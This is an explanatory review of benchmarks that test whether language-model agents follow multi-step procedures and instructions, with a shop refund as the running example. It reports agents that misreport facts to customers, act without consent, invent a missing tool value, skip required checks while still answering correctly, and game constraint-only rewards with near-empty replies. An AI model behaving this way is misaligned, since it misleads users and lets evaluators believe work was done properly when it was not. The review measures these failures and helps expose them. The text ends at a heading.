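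For the ten models that usually showed their work, Panda and colleagues also checked each step. They counted a step as correct if the model had applied the right operation to its own earlier values, so one mistake did not make every later step wrong. The share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% at 5 steps to 28% at 95.

That fall is only weak evidence that models make errors at a higher rate in longer procedures. Completing 28% of a 95-step procedure means getting about 27 steps in a row right, compared with 4.4 out of 5 in the short ones. A model that made an error on 3.9% of steps regardless of length would, on average, complete 89% of a 5-step procedure before its first error and 25% of a 95-step one, which is close to what the study found.

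Arithmetic mistakes were the most common first error at all lengths, but errors such as using the wrong earlier value, reversing two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors as procedures got longer. Even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 59.6% for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 33.6% for those of 85 to 95, so larger numbers don't explain the whole decline.

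Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step could reach for its values, which they call look-back. With a look-back of 1, a step can use only the previous result and the second input. With a look-back of 7, it can use any of the last seven results. They report that the deeper look-back lowered average accuracy by about 24 points. In procedures with mixed operations, and counting only outputs with visible steps, accuracy fell less, from 32.4% to 22.1%. The share of steps before the first error fell from 46.3% to 37.6%, with most of that drop already present at a look-back of 4. Models also picked the wrong earlier value more often. In the shop example, this would mean refunding the order total from the first lookup instead of the price of one mug.

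Seven of the ten models reached the right answer despite a wrong step in 12% to 20% of procedures. This can happen when no later step uses a step's result, so a model can get that step wrong or skip it without changing the answer, just as leaving the reason out of the order file doesn't change the refund. Even among outputs that appeared to contain exactly the right number of steps, only 36.9% had every step correct.

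Some failures had little to do with executing steps. At 95 steps, 43.1% of the wrong outputs contained no answer in the required format. This was partly because the prompt included instructions both to show all steps and to output only the final answer.

### What the average conceals

The formula pⁿ, which gives the chance of full success when constraints are independent, greatly underestimates accuracy at 95 steps. By this formula, an accuracy of 63% at 5 steps implies that models get each step right about 91.2% of the time. At that rate they would complete 95 steps correctly in only 0.015% of cases, but they actually do so in 20%.

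As with Vasileva's average, a mixture of strong and weak models can produce this result without any change in their error rates. Suppose a third of the models get 99.5% of steps right and the rest get 85.5% right:

| | Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all models | 91.2% | 63% | 0.015% |
| Strong third | 99.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% |
| Weak two-thirds | 85.5% | 45.7% | Almost 0% |
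| Average of strong and weak | | 63% | 21% |

The real models differed at least as much, with accuracy over the whole benchmark ranging from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two large Chinese models, scored about 56% overall. In outputs that showed their steps on two of the easier sets of problems, those two models scored 97% and 99%, while the smallest model scored 15%.

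The results also combine different kinds of problems. Accuracy was about 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, partly because repeated multiplication can produce numbers with nearly 200 digits. The fall from 63% to 20% therefore doesn't describe any particular model or procedure, and a buyer would need the curve for one model on one kind of task.

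For a single model, the formula can be too optimistic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how long a procedure a model can finish with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step could complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy could complete about 693 steps at the same success rate. A tiny improvement on a short test can therefore mean a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can complete.

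Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total as the words came in. The models had the full plan and all the information they needed. Without reasoning first, even Qwen3 32B went from almost perfect on the first turn to fully correct in fewer than half of cases within 15 turns. The researchers then put wrong totals into the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect.

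### Does mental arithmetic represent workplace procedures?

The arithmetic study may seem irrelevant to the shop, since a company would normally give such calculations to ordinary software. Panda and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to tool use, and they tested no commercial frontier models. Their procedures also have no branches, unlike the shop's policy, which depends on the delivery date. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

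Newer models can also handle far longer calculations than any refund requires. Sinha and colleagues allowed models to reason and measured how many steps each could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If a leading model skips the date check in a five-step policy, the length of the procedure is unlikely to be the reason.

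But a model with a calculator must still keep track of the procedure. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model in the arithmetic study, tools that did every calculation exactly. To compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, the model had to make 196 tool calls in order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next, and any mistake would make the hash wrong.

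On one hosting service, the model got 21 of 34 completed runs right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. However, another 71 runs on that service never produced an answer, and some of those were test runs that the researchers stopped. If all 105 runs count, the success rate is 20%. The model did much worse when the hosting software removed its earlier reasoning between calls, usually failing within its first 24 calls. A score for executing procedures can therefore depend on how a company runs the model as well as on the model.

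The errors also resembled those in the refund example. The model copied values into the wrong places, stopped early or left out steps. In seven long runs, it jumped from round 39 to round 48 of the 64 rounds, and none of those runs succeeded. An evaluator could detect the missing rounds from the hash alone, because every round affects it, but could not tell from the refund alone that the model had failed to record the reason.

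## Agents that reach the right result while breaking the procedure

Most tests of agents score only the final state. For the online shop, a program would check whether the order shows 18 euros refunded to the original card. This check is easy to run and objective, and it lets the agent choose how to do the task. But it also treats every run that ends in the same state as equally good. An agent that skips the email check still gets full marks if the person asking happens to be the customer. So does an agent that refunds 18 euros but tells the customer to expect 36, because the message doesn't change the order.

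*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a corrupt success when it reaches the required end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user.

### τ-bench and repeated attempts

τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn, Razavi and Narasimhan introduced in 2024, is a widely used test that relies mainly on end states. The agent works in customer service for an airline or an online retailer. It has a written policy and a set of tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders, and another language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that a correct run would leave. Some tasks add further checks, for instance on whether the agent took a particular action.

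In one airline run that Cao and colleagues analysed, a customer wanted to move a trip to the following day on the cheapest economy flights. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking booked the right flights and got full marks. But it told the customer that the second flight left at 5 pm, although the booking system listed 11 pm. And when the system rejected the certificate the customer had chosen for the refund, the agent put the money on a gift card without asking.

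An agent may also handle a request well once and badly the next time. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts. The similar-looking pass@k is the share on which it succeeds at least once. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds every time with probability pᵏ and at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging these values over all tasks gives the expected pass^k and pass@k. Two agents with the same success rate can have very different results:

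| Agent | Success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 75% of tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 32% | 99.6% |

A shop could have its staff handle the tasks that the first agent can't do, but the second agent might fail any customer on any day.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a success rate of 79%, a pass^4 of 58% and a pass@4 of 92%. So it solved 58% of the tasks every time, 34% some of the time and 8% never.

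But repeating a test doesn't reveal errors that the test can't detect. An agent that always pays before checking the delivery date will have a perfect pass^k if every parcel in the test arrived recently.

### Checking actions against a graph

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automatically checks whether an agent follows the required procedure. The agent gets its rules in plain language, while a separate program enforces the same rules in code and serves as the answer key. A rule may require a single condition, all of several conditions, at least one of several, or several that the agent must verify in a fixed order. For example, before scheduling a driving test, the agent must verify that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test.

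A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

- The agent takes no action whose conditions don't hold.
- The final database matches the one that the program produces.
- The agent carries out every required check before the action that depends on it.

The last requirement uses a directed graph, with arrows from each check to the actions that need it. For the refund policy, arrows would run from the email check and the date check to the payment, but none would connect the two checks. If the agent paid first and looked up the date afterwards, the conditions would still hold and the database would still match, but the run would fail because the payment came before a check it needed. Li and colleagues included this requirement because an agent can make the right decision by guessing.

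The test cases also varied in which conditions were met, so the right response was sometimes to refuse. An agent that approves everything does badly on such a test even if nobody checks the steps it took.

The benchmark's first version had 663 tasks in five domains, compared with 165 tasks in τ-bench. It is now called SOPBench and, according to Li (2025), has 167 tools, seven customer service domains and over 900 test cases. On the first version, GPT-4o passed 69.1% of tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2% and Llama 3.1 70B 31.1%. Results varied widely by domain. Claude passed 71.9% of the banking tasks but only 33.3% of the library tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 91.5% in healthcare, the only domain in which the researchers could afford to test it. Models did worse when the rules were more complex or when users tried to talk them into a forbidden action.

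### Industrial procedures

*SOP-Bench* is a separate benchmark from Amazon, despite its similar name. For the current version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), industry experts wrote procedures for work such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft. A language model then generated the tools and data, which people checked. The benchmark has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains.

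The benchmark's main score is the share of tasks on which the agent's final answer is correct, so it doesn't grade the steps. Claude Opus 4 had the best average, 72.4%, using agent software that alternates reasoning with actions. With the same software, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower, at 68.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.3%, down from 68.7% for Sonnet 4. The best score on each procedure ranged from 100% for patient registration to 58% for verifying a business customer, and different models led on different procedures.

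Logs from the first version of *SOP-Bench*, published a year earlier (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), show how agents departed from procedures. When a tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, the agent invented a value between 0 and 100. It also skipped steps. In a task that required 5 of the 25 available tools, it called at least one wrong tool in every run.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in those tests, completed only 27% or 48% of the tasks, depending on the agent software. In the current version, it completes about 65% with either kind of software. Much of the early failure therefore probably came from the tasks, tools and software, which shows how hard it is to attribute a low score to the model alone.

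### Complicated business instructions

*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes its procedures from the records of Meituan, a Chinese company whose services include food delivery. Its 397 tasks cover 23 business scenarios, and the instructions average 5,040 tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. The model reads the procedure and some input, often a conversation with a customer. It takes no actions and only returns an answer, such as the reply the procedure prescribes at that point.

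The three best of the 18 models got about a third of the tasks right. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode scored highest, at 46 out of 100. It scored 64 on procedures with long chains of decisions and 32 on those with many options at each decision. A wrong answer in the correct format earns 20 points, so a score of 32 means only about 15% of the answers were right.

Claude Opus 4 gave 227 wrong answers in a valid format. It took a wrong branch or skipped a step in 151 of them, misunderstood the conversation in 149, and miscalculated in 60. Some answers contained more than one kind of error. In the long procedures, models often skipped a step because they incorrectly treated the conditions for a later one as already met. They also missed changes of mind, such as when a customer threatened to file a complaint and then decided to let the matter go, but models still handled it as a complaint.

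Wang and colleagues chose inputs that had caused trouble for Meituan's own staff, so these error rates are probably higher than those in everyday work.

The refund example shows how much these four benchmarks differ in what they can detect:

| Benchmark | Date check after a payment that was due | Reason missing from the order file | Wrong amount in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Usually missed | Found if the file is in the database | Missed unless the task has a special check |
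| SOPBench | Found | Found | Missed |
| SOP-Bench | Missed | Missed unless it affects the final answer | Missed unless it affects the final answer |
| SOP-Maze | Not tested, as the model takes no actions | Not tested | Found only if the answer includes the amount |

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao and colleagues designed Procedure-Aware Evaluation to examine both actions and messages. It reports four groups of measures, which they call axes:

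- Utility is success by the benchmark's own standard.
- Efficiency covers time, tokens, tool calls and redundant work.
- Interaction quality covers the user's side, such as how many messages the user has to write, whether the agent respects the user's wishes and whether it answers every question.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent keeps to the policy and tells the truth about it, about its own actions and about the data.

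Procedural integrity consists of four tests, each of which compares two parts of the record:

| Test | What the evaluator compares | A failure in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions and policy | Paying before checking the date |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy and its actual text | Telling the customer that the limit is 14 days |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions and the actions taken | Claiming to have recorded the reason |
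| Data faithfulness | Facts given to the user and the tools' output | Announcing a refund of 36 euros |

A run scores 1 or 0 on each test. Gated success multiplies the results:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success. I₁ to I₄ are the four integrity tests, I₅ is whether the agent respected the user's wishes, and I₆ is whether it answered the user's questions. A single zero makes the product zero, so an agent can't compensate for an invented price by being quick or polite. The formula leaves out tone, privacy and use of the right account because every model in the study scored perfectly on all three.

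The study tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four trials for each task in τ-bench's retail and airline domains. GPT-4.1 played the customer and GPT-5 judged the transcripts.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, success | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Retail, gated success | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Retail, corrupt share of successes | 27% | 56% | 76% |
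| Retail, pass^4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Retail, gated pass^4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Airline, success | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Airline, gated success | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Airline, corrupt share of successes | 27% | 38% | 78% |

Mistral ranks second in retail by ordinary success but last by gated success, where it is 11 points behind Kimi. In the airline domain, the order is the same by both measures because Kimi is already ahead by ordinary success.

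The retail reversal seems to come from the two models failing in different ways. Kimi left out an average of 0.67 required actions per run, compared with 0.23 for Mistral, and a missing action usually shows in the final state of the database. Mistral more often finished the job but got the facts wrong. It reported data accurately in only 59% of retail runs, against Kimi's 91%, and followed the policy in 50%, against Kimi's 73%. In one airline run, it told a customer that the total was $282 when the figures from its tools added up to $542. A test of end states therefore penalises Kimi's typical mistake much more than Mistral's.

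Even GPT-5 completed only 24% of the retail tasks properly in all four attempts. It completed 87% properly at least once, so it could do most of the tasks by the rules but didn't do so reliably.

### How far to trust the reversal

These results depend on GPT-5's judgements, which Cao and colleagues checked. When GPT-5 reported a forbidden or unnecessary action, a program compared the agent's actions with those the task required, and confirmed about 90% of the reports. People checked 150 randomly chosen judgements about other kinds of error and confirmed 89%. The researchers also read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had classed as corrupt successes, and agreed with it on 94% to 95%.

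Errors at this rate would not undo the reversal. For Mistral to tie with Kimi in retail, the judge would have to be wrong about 21% of the successes it rejected for Mistral and none of those it rejected for Kimi. If it were wrong equally often about both, it would have to be wrong about 61% of the successes it rejected for each.

GPT-5's lead is less certain because it graded its own runs. The review of the 131 runs covers only those in which GPT-5 had reported a violation, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed or whether it graded its own runs more leniently. Self-grading matters less when comparing Kimi with Mistral, since GPT-5 graded both.

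The gate also treats all violations alike. One Kimi run failed because the agent said customers couldn't change basic economy tickets, without mentioning that they could upgrade the cabin. In a Mistral run, a customer agreed to pay $69 but the agent charged $209. Both runs score zero, although only the second cost the customer money. A model with many small inaccuracies could therefore rank below one with fewer but more expensive mistakes. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would require someone to decide how many incomplete statements are as bad as one wrong charge.

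Some problems lie in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 refused and eventually offered to book a new flight, which was allowed. The simulated customer accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never made the booking. It got full marks because the database hadn't changed. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, GPT-5 would have booked the flight and scored zero. Scoring by end state can therefore fail an agent for a legitimate solution that the task's designers didn't foresee.

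Three models are too few to estimate how often gating changes a ranking. None of them is among the leading models of late 2026, so the study is better evidence of how large an effect outcome scores can hide than of how the models now on sale perform.

### Correct answers without the work

On SOP-Bench, an agent can give the right answer without carrying out the procedure at all. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured how often this happens across 15,475 trials with four open models on 13 of the benchmark's procedures. The model either received the whole procedure in its prompt or got it one step at a time from a server, which released each new step only after the model had reported on the previous one.

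Raw success is the share of trials with a correct final answer. Grounded success counts a correct answer only if the agent also called at least half of the tools the task was expected to need. When models had the whole procedure, 2.1% to 4.5% of trials ended with a correct but ungrounded answer. The problem was much worse in the procedure for verifying business customers, where 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. A bank that relied on those answers would have approved or rejected companies without doing most of the checks.

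Clearer instructions can make the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to name each tool, decision threshold and obligation. DeepSeek V3.2's raw success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but the share of its correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, apparently because the added detail let the model infer some answers without using the tools.

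Releasing one step at a time reduced ungrounded answers to 0.2% or 0.3% of trials. Its effect on accuracy depended on the model:

| Model | Grounded success, whole procedure | Grounded success, one step at a time | Change in raw success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

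Only the small model, Ministral, clearly improved in grounded success. The three larger models gave fewer correct answers overall, though their runs became easier to predict and audit. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. For Kimi K2.5, the average trial rose from 2.1 to 4.4 US cents and from 37 to 81 seconds.

Average grounded success fell most on procedures with many branches, probably because the model couldn't look ahead. It fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14 points on the harder of two procedures for detecting referral fraud. A server that chose the next step from the results so far might avoid some of this loss. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related approach, in which a program turns the procedure into executable pseudo-code and shows the model the part it is working on.

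The measure of grounded success requires an agent to use at least half of the expected tools, regardless of the order of the calls, the values it enters or whether it uses the results. If each step of the refund policy had its own tool, an agent that used three of the five to check the email address, pay and send the confirmation would count as following the procedure, even though it never checked the date or recorded the reason. By this lenient standard, releasing one step at a time raised the share of runs that followed the procedure from 92% to 99% for GLM 5 and from 95% to 99% for Kimi K2.5. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the same change lowered the share from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. Whether these two models improved depends on how much of a procedure an agent must complete to count as having followed it.

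### When a departure from the procedure matters

Some departures from a procedure do no harm, and some lead to better results. Schabert and Peters found an example in a warehouse inspection procedure, which they excluded from the main study because its barcode-checking tool was faulty and contradicted the correct value in 62 of 150 test cases. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45% of answers right when it followed the procedure step by step. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it got 57% right because it ignored the tool and read the value from the task data.

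An evaluator who insisted on the prescribed steps would have preferred the less accurate run. But the researchers discovered that the tool was broken from the step-by-step records, in which the agent followed its instructions and still got the wrong answer, not from the higher score. An agent that reported the contradiction would have been more useful than one that silently worked around it.

Written procedures also tend to specify more order than the work requires, because a numbered list puts every step in sequence. SOPBench's graph records only the dependencies, so it avoids penalising harmless changes of order.

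Order does matter when a check decides whether an action may go ahead and the action is hard to undo. Suppose 2% of the shop's refund requests arrive after the deadline. An agent that pays before looking at the date would score 98% on a test with the usual mix of requests, even though it would pay every late request, which the policy forbids. Evaluators can expose this habit by including more late requests in the test or by checking the order of actions in every run. Order also matters for consent. Kimi could have asked the customer about the gift card before using it, but asking afterwards would not have given the customer a choice.

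Completing every step matters when someone needs the step itself as well as its result. A bank may have to prove that it checked a company's identity, and it can't do that if its agent guessed correctly without checking. A shop would lose nothing if its agent recorded the reason for a refund just after the payment instead of just before, but it would lose that information if the agent never recorded the reason.

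## How training can raise reasoning scores and weaken instruction following

Developers often improve a model's mathematical ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the rewarded kinds of response more likely. A program can assign the rewards because the answers are easy to check. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, and a problem asks for a solution of at most 60 words, a correct solution of 85 words gets the same reward as one within the limit.

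### What the reward leaves out

In a common version of the method, the model writes several responses to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose half of a model's responses keep to a word limit, and 40% of those are correct, compared with 60% of the longer ones, because extra working helps. Only 40% of all the correct responses keep to the limit, so training that favours correct answers also favours breaking the limit. If length made no difference to correctness, the reward would neither weaken compliance with the limit nor protect it.

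A model can also forget what it learned in an earlier stage of training. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a model trained in five successive stages, with instruction following last. Compared with training without earlier material, mixing it into later stages raised the final model's scores by 2.7 points in mathematics and 9.4 points in safety. Instruction following hardly changed, since no later stage could make the model forget it. A model trained on mathematics last would presumably risk forgetting how to follow instructions.

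### Mathematics training in MathIF

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built MathIF to measure the effect of such training. MathIF has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. The researchers then trained four small Qwen models. Fine-tuning taught the models to imitate about 18,000 correct solutions that a stronger model had written with long reasoning, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

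| Model | Measure | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All constraints met | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| | Mathematics | 1.2% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All constraints met | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| | Mathematics | 13.6% | 23.1% | 32.8% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | All constraints met | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |
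| | Mathematics | 18.9% | 14.4% | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | All constraints met | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| | Mathematics | 20.7% | 29.1% | 40.7% | 32.6% |

Mathematics scores improved in 11 of the 12 cases and compliance fell in all 12, but most of the drops were small. A drop from 10.0% to 9.5% is a difference of two prompts, which could easily be chance. The clearest result is for Qwen2.5 7B, whose fully compliant responses fell from 67 to 32 after both kinds of training. All four models started with low compliance, so the experiment can't show how much a model that follows instructions well would lose.

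Longer reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues gave another small model more reinforcement learning but cut off its responses at about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.1% and its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8%. They suggest that long reasoning separates the constraint from the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

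They also tested 23 finished reasoning models, the best of which met every constraint in only 50.7% of prompts. Across these models, compliance correlates at about 0.77 with accuracy on the same problems without constraints, much as the general factor would predict. Models that were better at mathematics usually complied better too, even though in the training experiments, training a given model on mathematics made it comply less. Both can be true because finished models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

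### The same model with and without explicit reasoning

Reasoning might also affect compliance without any new training. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most of them both with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering. Explicit reasoning lowered IFEval scores for 13 of 14 models and ComplexBench scores for all 14. The losses varied widely, with Llama 3 8B falling from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

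Li and colleagues read the responses to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with requirements such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a simple limit, or added something helpful that violated a rule, such as an English translation in a response that had to be entirely in another language.

Their explanation involves attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They calculated the average weight on the words stating the constraints while the model wrote its answer. This average was usually lower after explicit reasoning, and it fell further in cases where reasoning had made compliance worse. But the weights on all earlier tokens add up to 1, so long reasoning tends to draw weight away from the prompt even when it does no harm. The researchers did not test whether altering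 the attention weights changed compliance. They found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance, contrary to the MathIF results.

They tried four remedies: adding worked examples to the prompt, having the model review its first response, letting the model decide whether to reason, and training a separate classifier to decide. The table gives the share of IFEval constraints met under loose scoring.

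| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit reasoning | 75.2% | 63.6% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Explicit reasoning | 59.0% | 57.7% | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Worked examples | 36.8% | 63.4% | 87.4% | 85.2% |
| Review of first response | 65.1% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| Model decides | 59.0% | 59.7% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Classifier decides | 69.7% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 84.2% |

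The researchers recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but it mostly recovers the points lost to reasoning. Three of these four models scored higher with no explicit reasoning at all than with the classifier. Having the model review its response worked better on IFEval but required a second run, and it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench's harder instructions.

Asking a model to reason also changes the prompt, which could itself affect the result. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this by switching the built-in reasoning of Qwen3 and Hunyuan models on and off while keeping the prompts the same. With reasoning on, the share of IFEval prompts in which Qwen3 models followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. That share rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points for three of the four Hunyuan models and stayed the same for the other.

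These averages are small, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or the reverse in the Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised scores by 5.3 points on constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as a word count, and lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. In the online shop's confirmation, reasoning would therefore tend to help the model meet the 60-word limit and make it more likely to get a fixed closing phrase wrong. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Among responses of similar length, the loss on exact constraints shrank to about two points, so most of it may arise because longer answers offer more chances for a slip.

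All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for newer ones don't show that reasoning generally harms compliance. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on format constraints by 15 points. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its model also scores higher on IFBench when it reasons. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen3.6 27B worse at a palindrome test and had almost no effect on Gemma 4 31B, but its tasks test how models handle individual characters more than whether they follow instructions. Even for older models, the result depends on the test. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's instruction-following score from 74.3 to 78.4. None of these studies repeats MathIF's training comparison on a 2026 model.

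### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about how a model should reason. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as reasoning in Hindi, using fewer than 80 words or avoiding commas. In one version, the rule applied to the reasoning the model produces before its answer. In the other, the model had to write out its reasoning in the answer and follow the rule there.

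Average compliance was 15.6% in the reasoning text and 57.3% in the answer. The best model, a large version of Qwen3, reached 25.0% and 78.7%. None of the six models produced reasoning text in JSON or all capitals when told to, although DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

For many users only the second figure matters. The shop's customer reads the confirmation and never sees the reasoning, so the customer isn't affected if the model reasoned in English or used too many commas. Compliance in the reasoning matters to the shop if the shop pays for every reasoning token, or if an auditor has to read the reasoning in a particular language. It also matters to a company that sends the reasoning to other software that requires a specific format. A buyer therefore needs to know which text a compliance score refers to.

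In 2025, training a model to follow rules for its reasoning text seemed to reduce its accuracy. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on reasoning that obeyed such rules. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy dropped to 68%.

A more selective method has since avoided most of that loss. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an editing program to find the first point where the reasoning of Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, broke the rule. The program replaced a few tokens there and let the model continue, repeating this if the model broke the rule again. Training then rewarded only the replacements, which averaged fewer than two tokens each, instead of making the model imitate a whole solution.

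| Training | Compliance on ReasonIF | Compliance with unfamiliar rules | Correct answers on ReasonIF | Correct answers on olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 96% | 61% |
| Imitating its own corrected reasoning | 40% | 5% | 97% | 61% |
| Imitating other complete reasoning ("SFT-GPT") | 92% | 63% | 94% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 91% | 60% |
| Edits to a fixed set of responses | 87% | 68% | 95% | 57% |
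| Edits to new responses during training | 97% | 34% | 95% | 59% |

Two methods raised compliance above 90%, but one lowered the score on olympiad problems by 18 points and the other by only two. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the training method. The most compliant version was much weaker on rules it had not been trained on, so part of the gain is specific to the six kinds of rule in the test. Yakovleva and colleagues measured correct answers without any rule in the prompt. Their results show that the model kept its mathematical ability, but they do not show how well it solves problems while following a rule.

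### When only the constraints earn a reward

Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints causes the opposite problem. Suppose the shop trained a model with a program that checks only whether a message has at most 60 words, contains no commas and ends with "Your refund is on its way." That sentence alone would get full marks without telling the customer the refund amount.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B (*LIFT*, 2026). They trained one copy on IFTrain, the training set published with IFBench, and rewarded it only for passing constraint checks. They trained another on their own tasks, which ask for a document on a given topic, and rewarded it for meeting the constraints and for including the required content, which a language model judged.

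| Test | Before training | Constraint checks only | Content and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on constraint checks raised the IFBench score by 16 points but slightly lowered the scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, whose criteria also cover content. Those two declines are too small to prove much by themselves, but the responses are more convincing evidence. During training, the median response to a set of test prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, then to 18 after further training. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Some contained little besides the required words, and others had headings with nothing under them.

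The model that was also rewarded for content wrote responses of several hundred words and never produced these short, high-scoring ones. Its training tasks were also longer and structured differently, which might explain the difference. Goldstein and colleagues therefore trained another version on prompts in IFTrain's style but with content in the reward, and its responses did not collapse either. However, rewarding content improved IFBench scores by only 0.8 points. Learning to write proper documents with constraints doesn't necessarily make a model better at following unfamiliar, exact constraints.

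### Rewarding both

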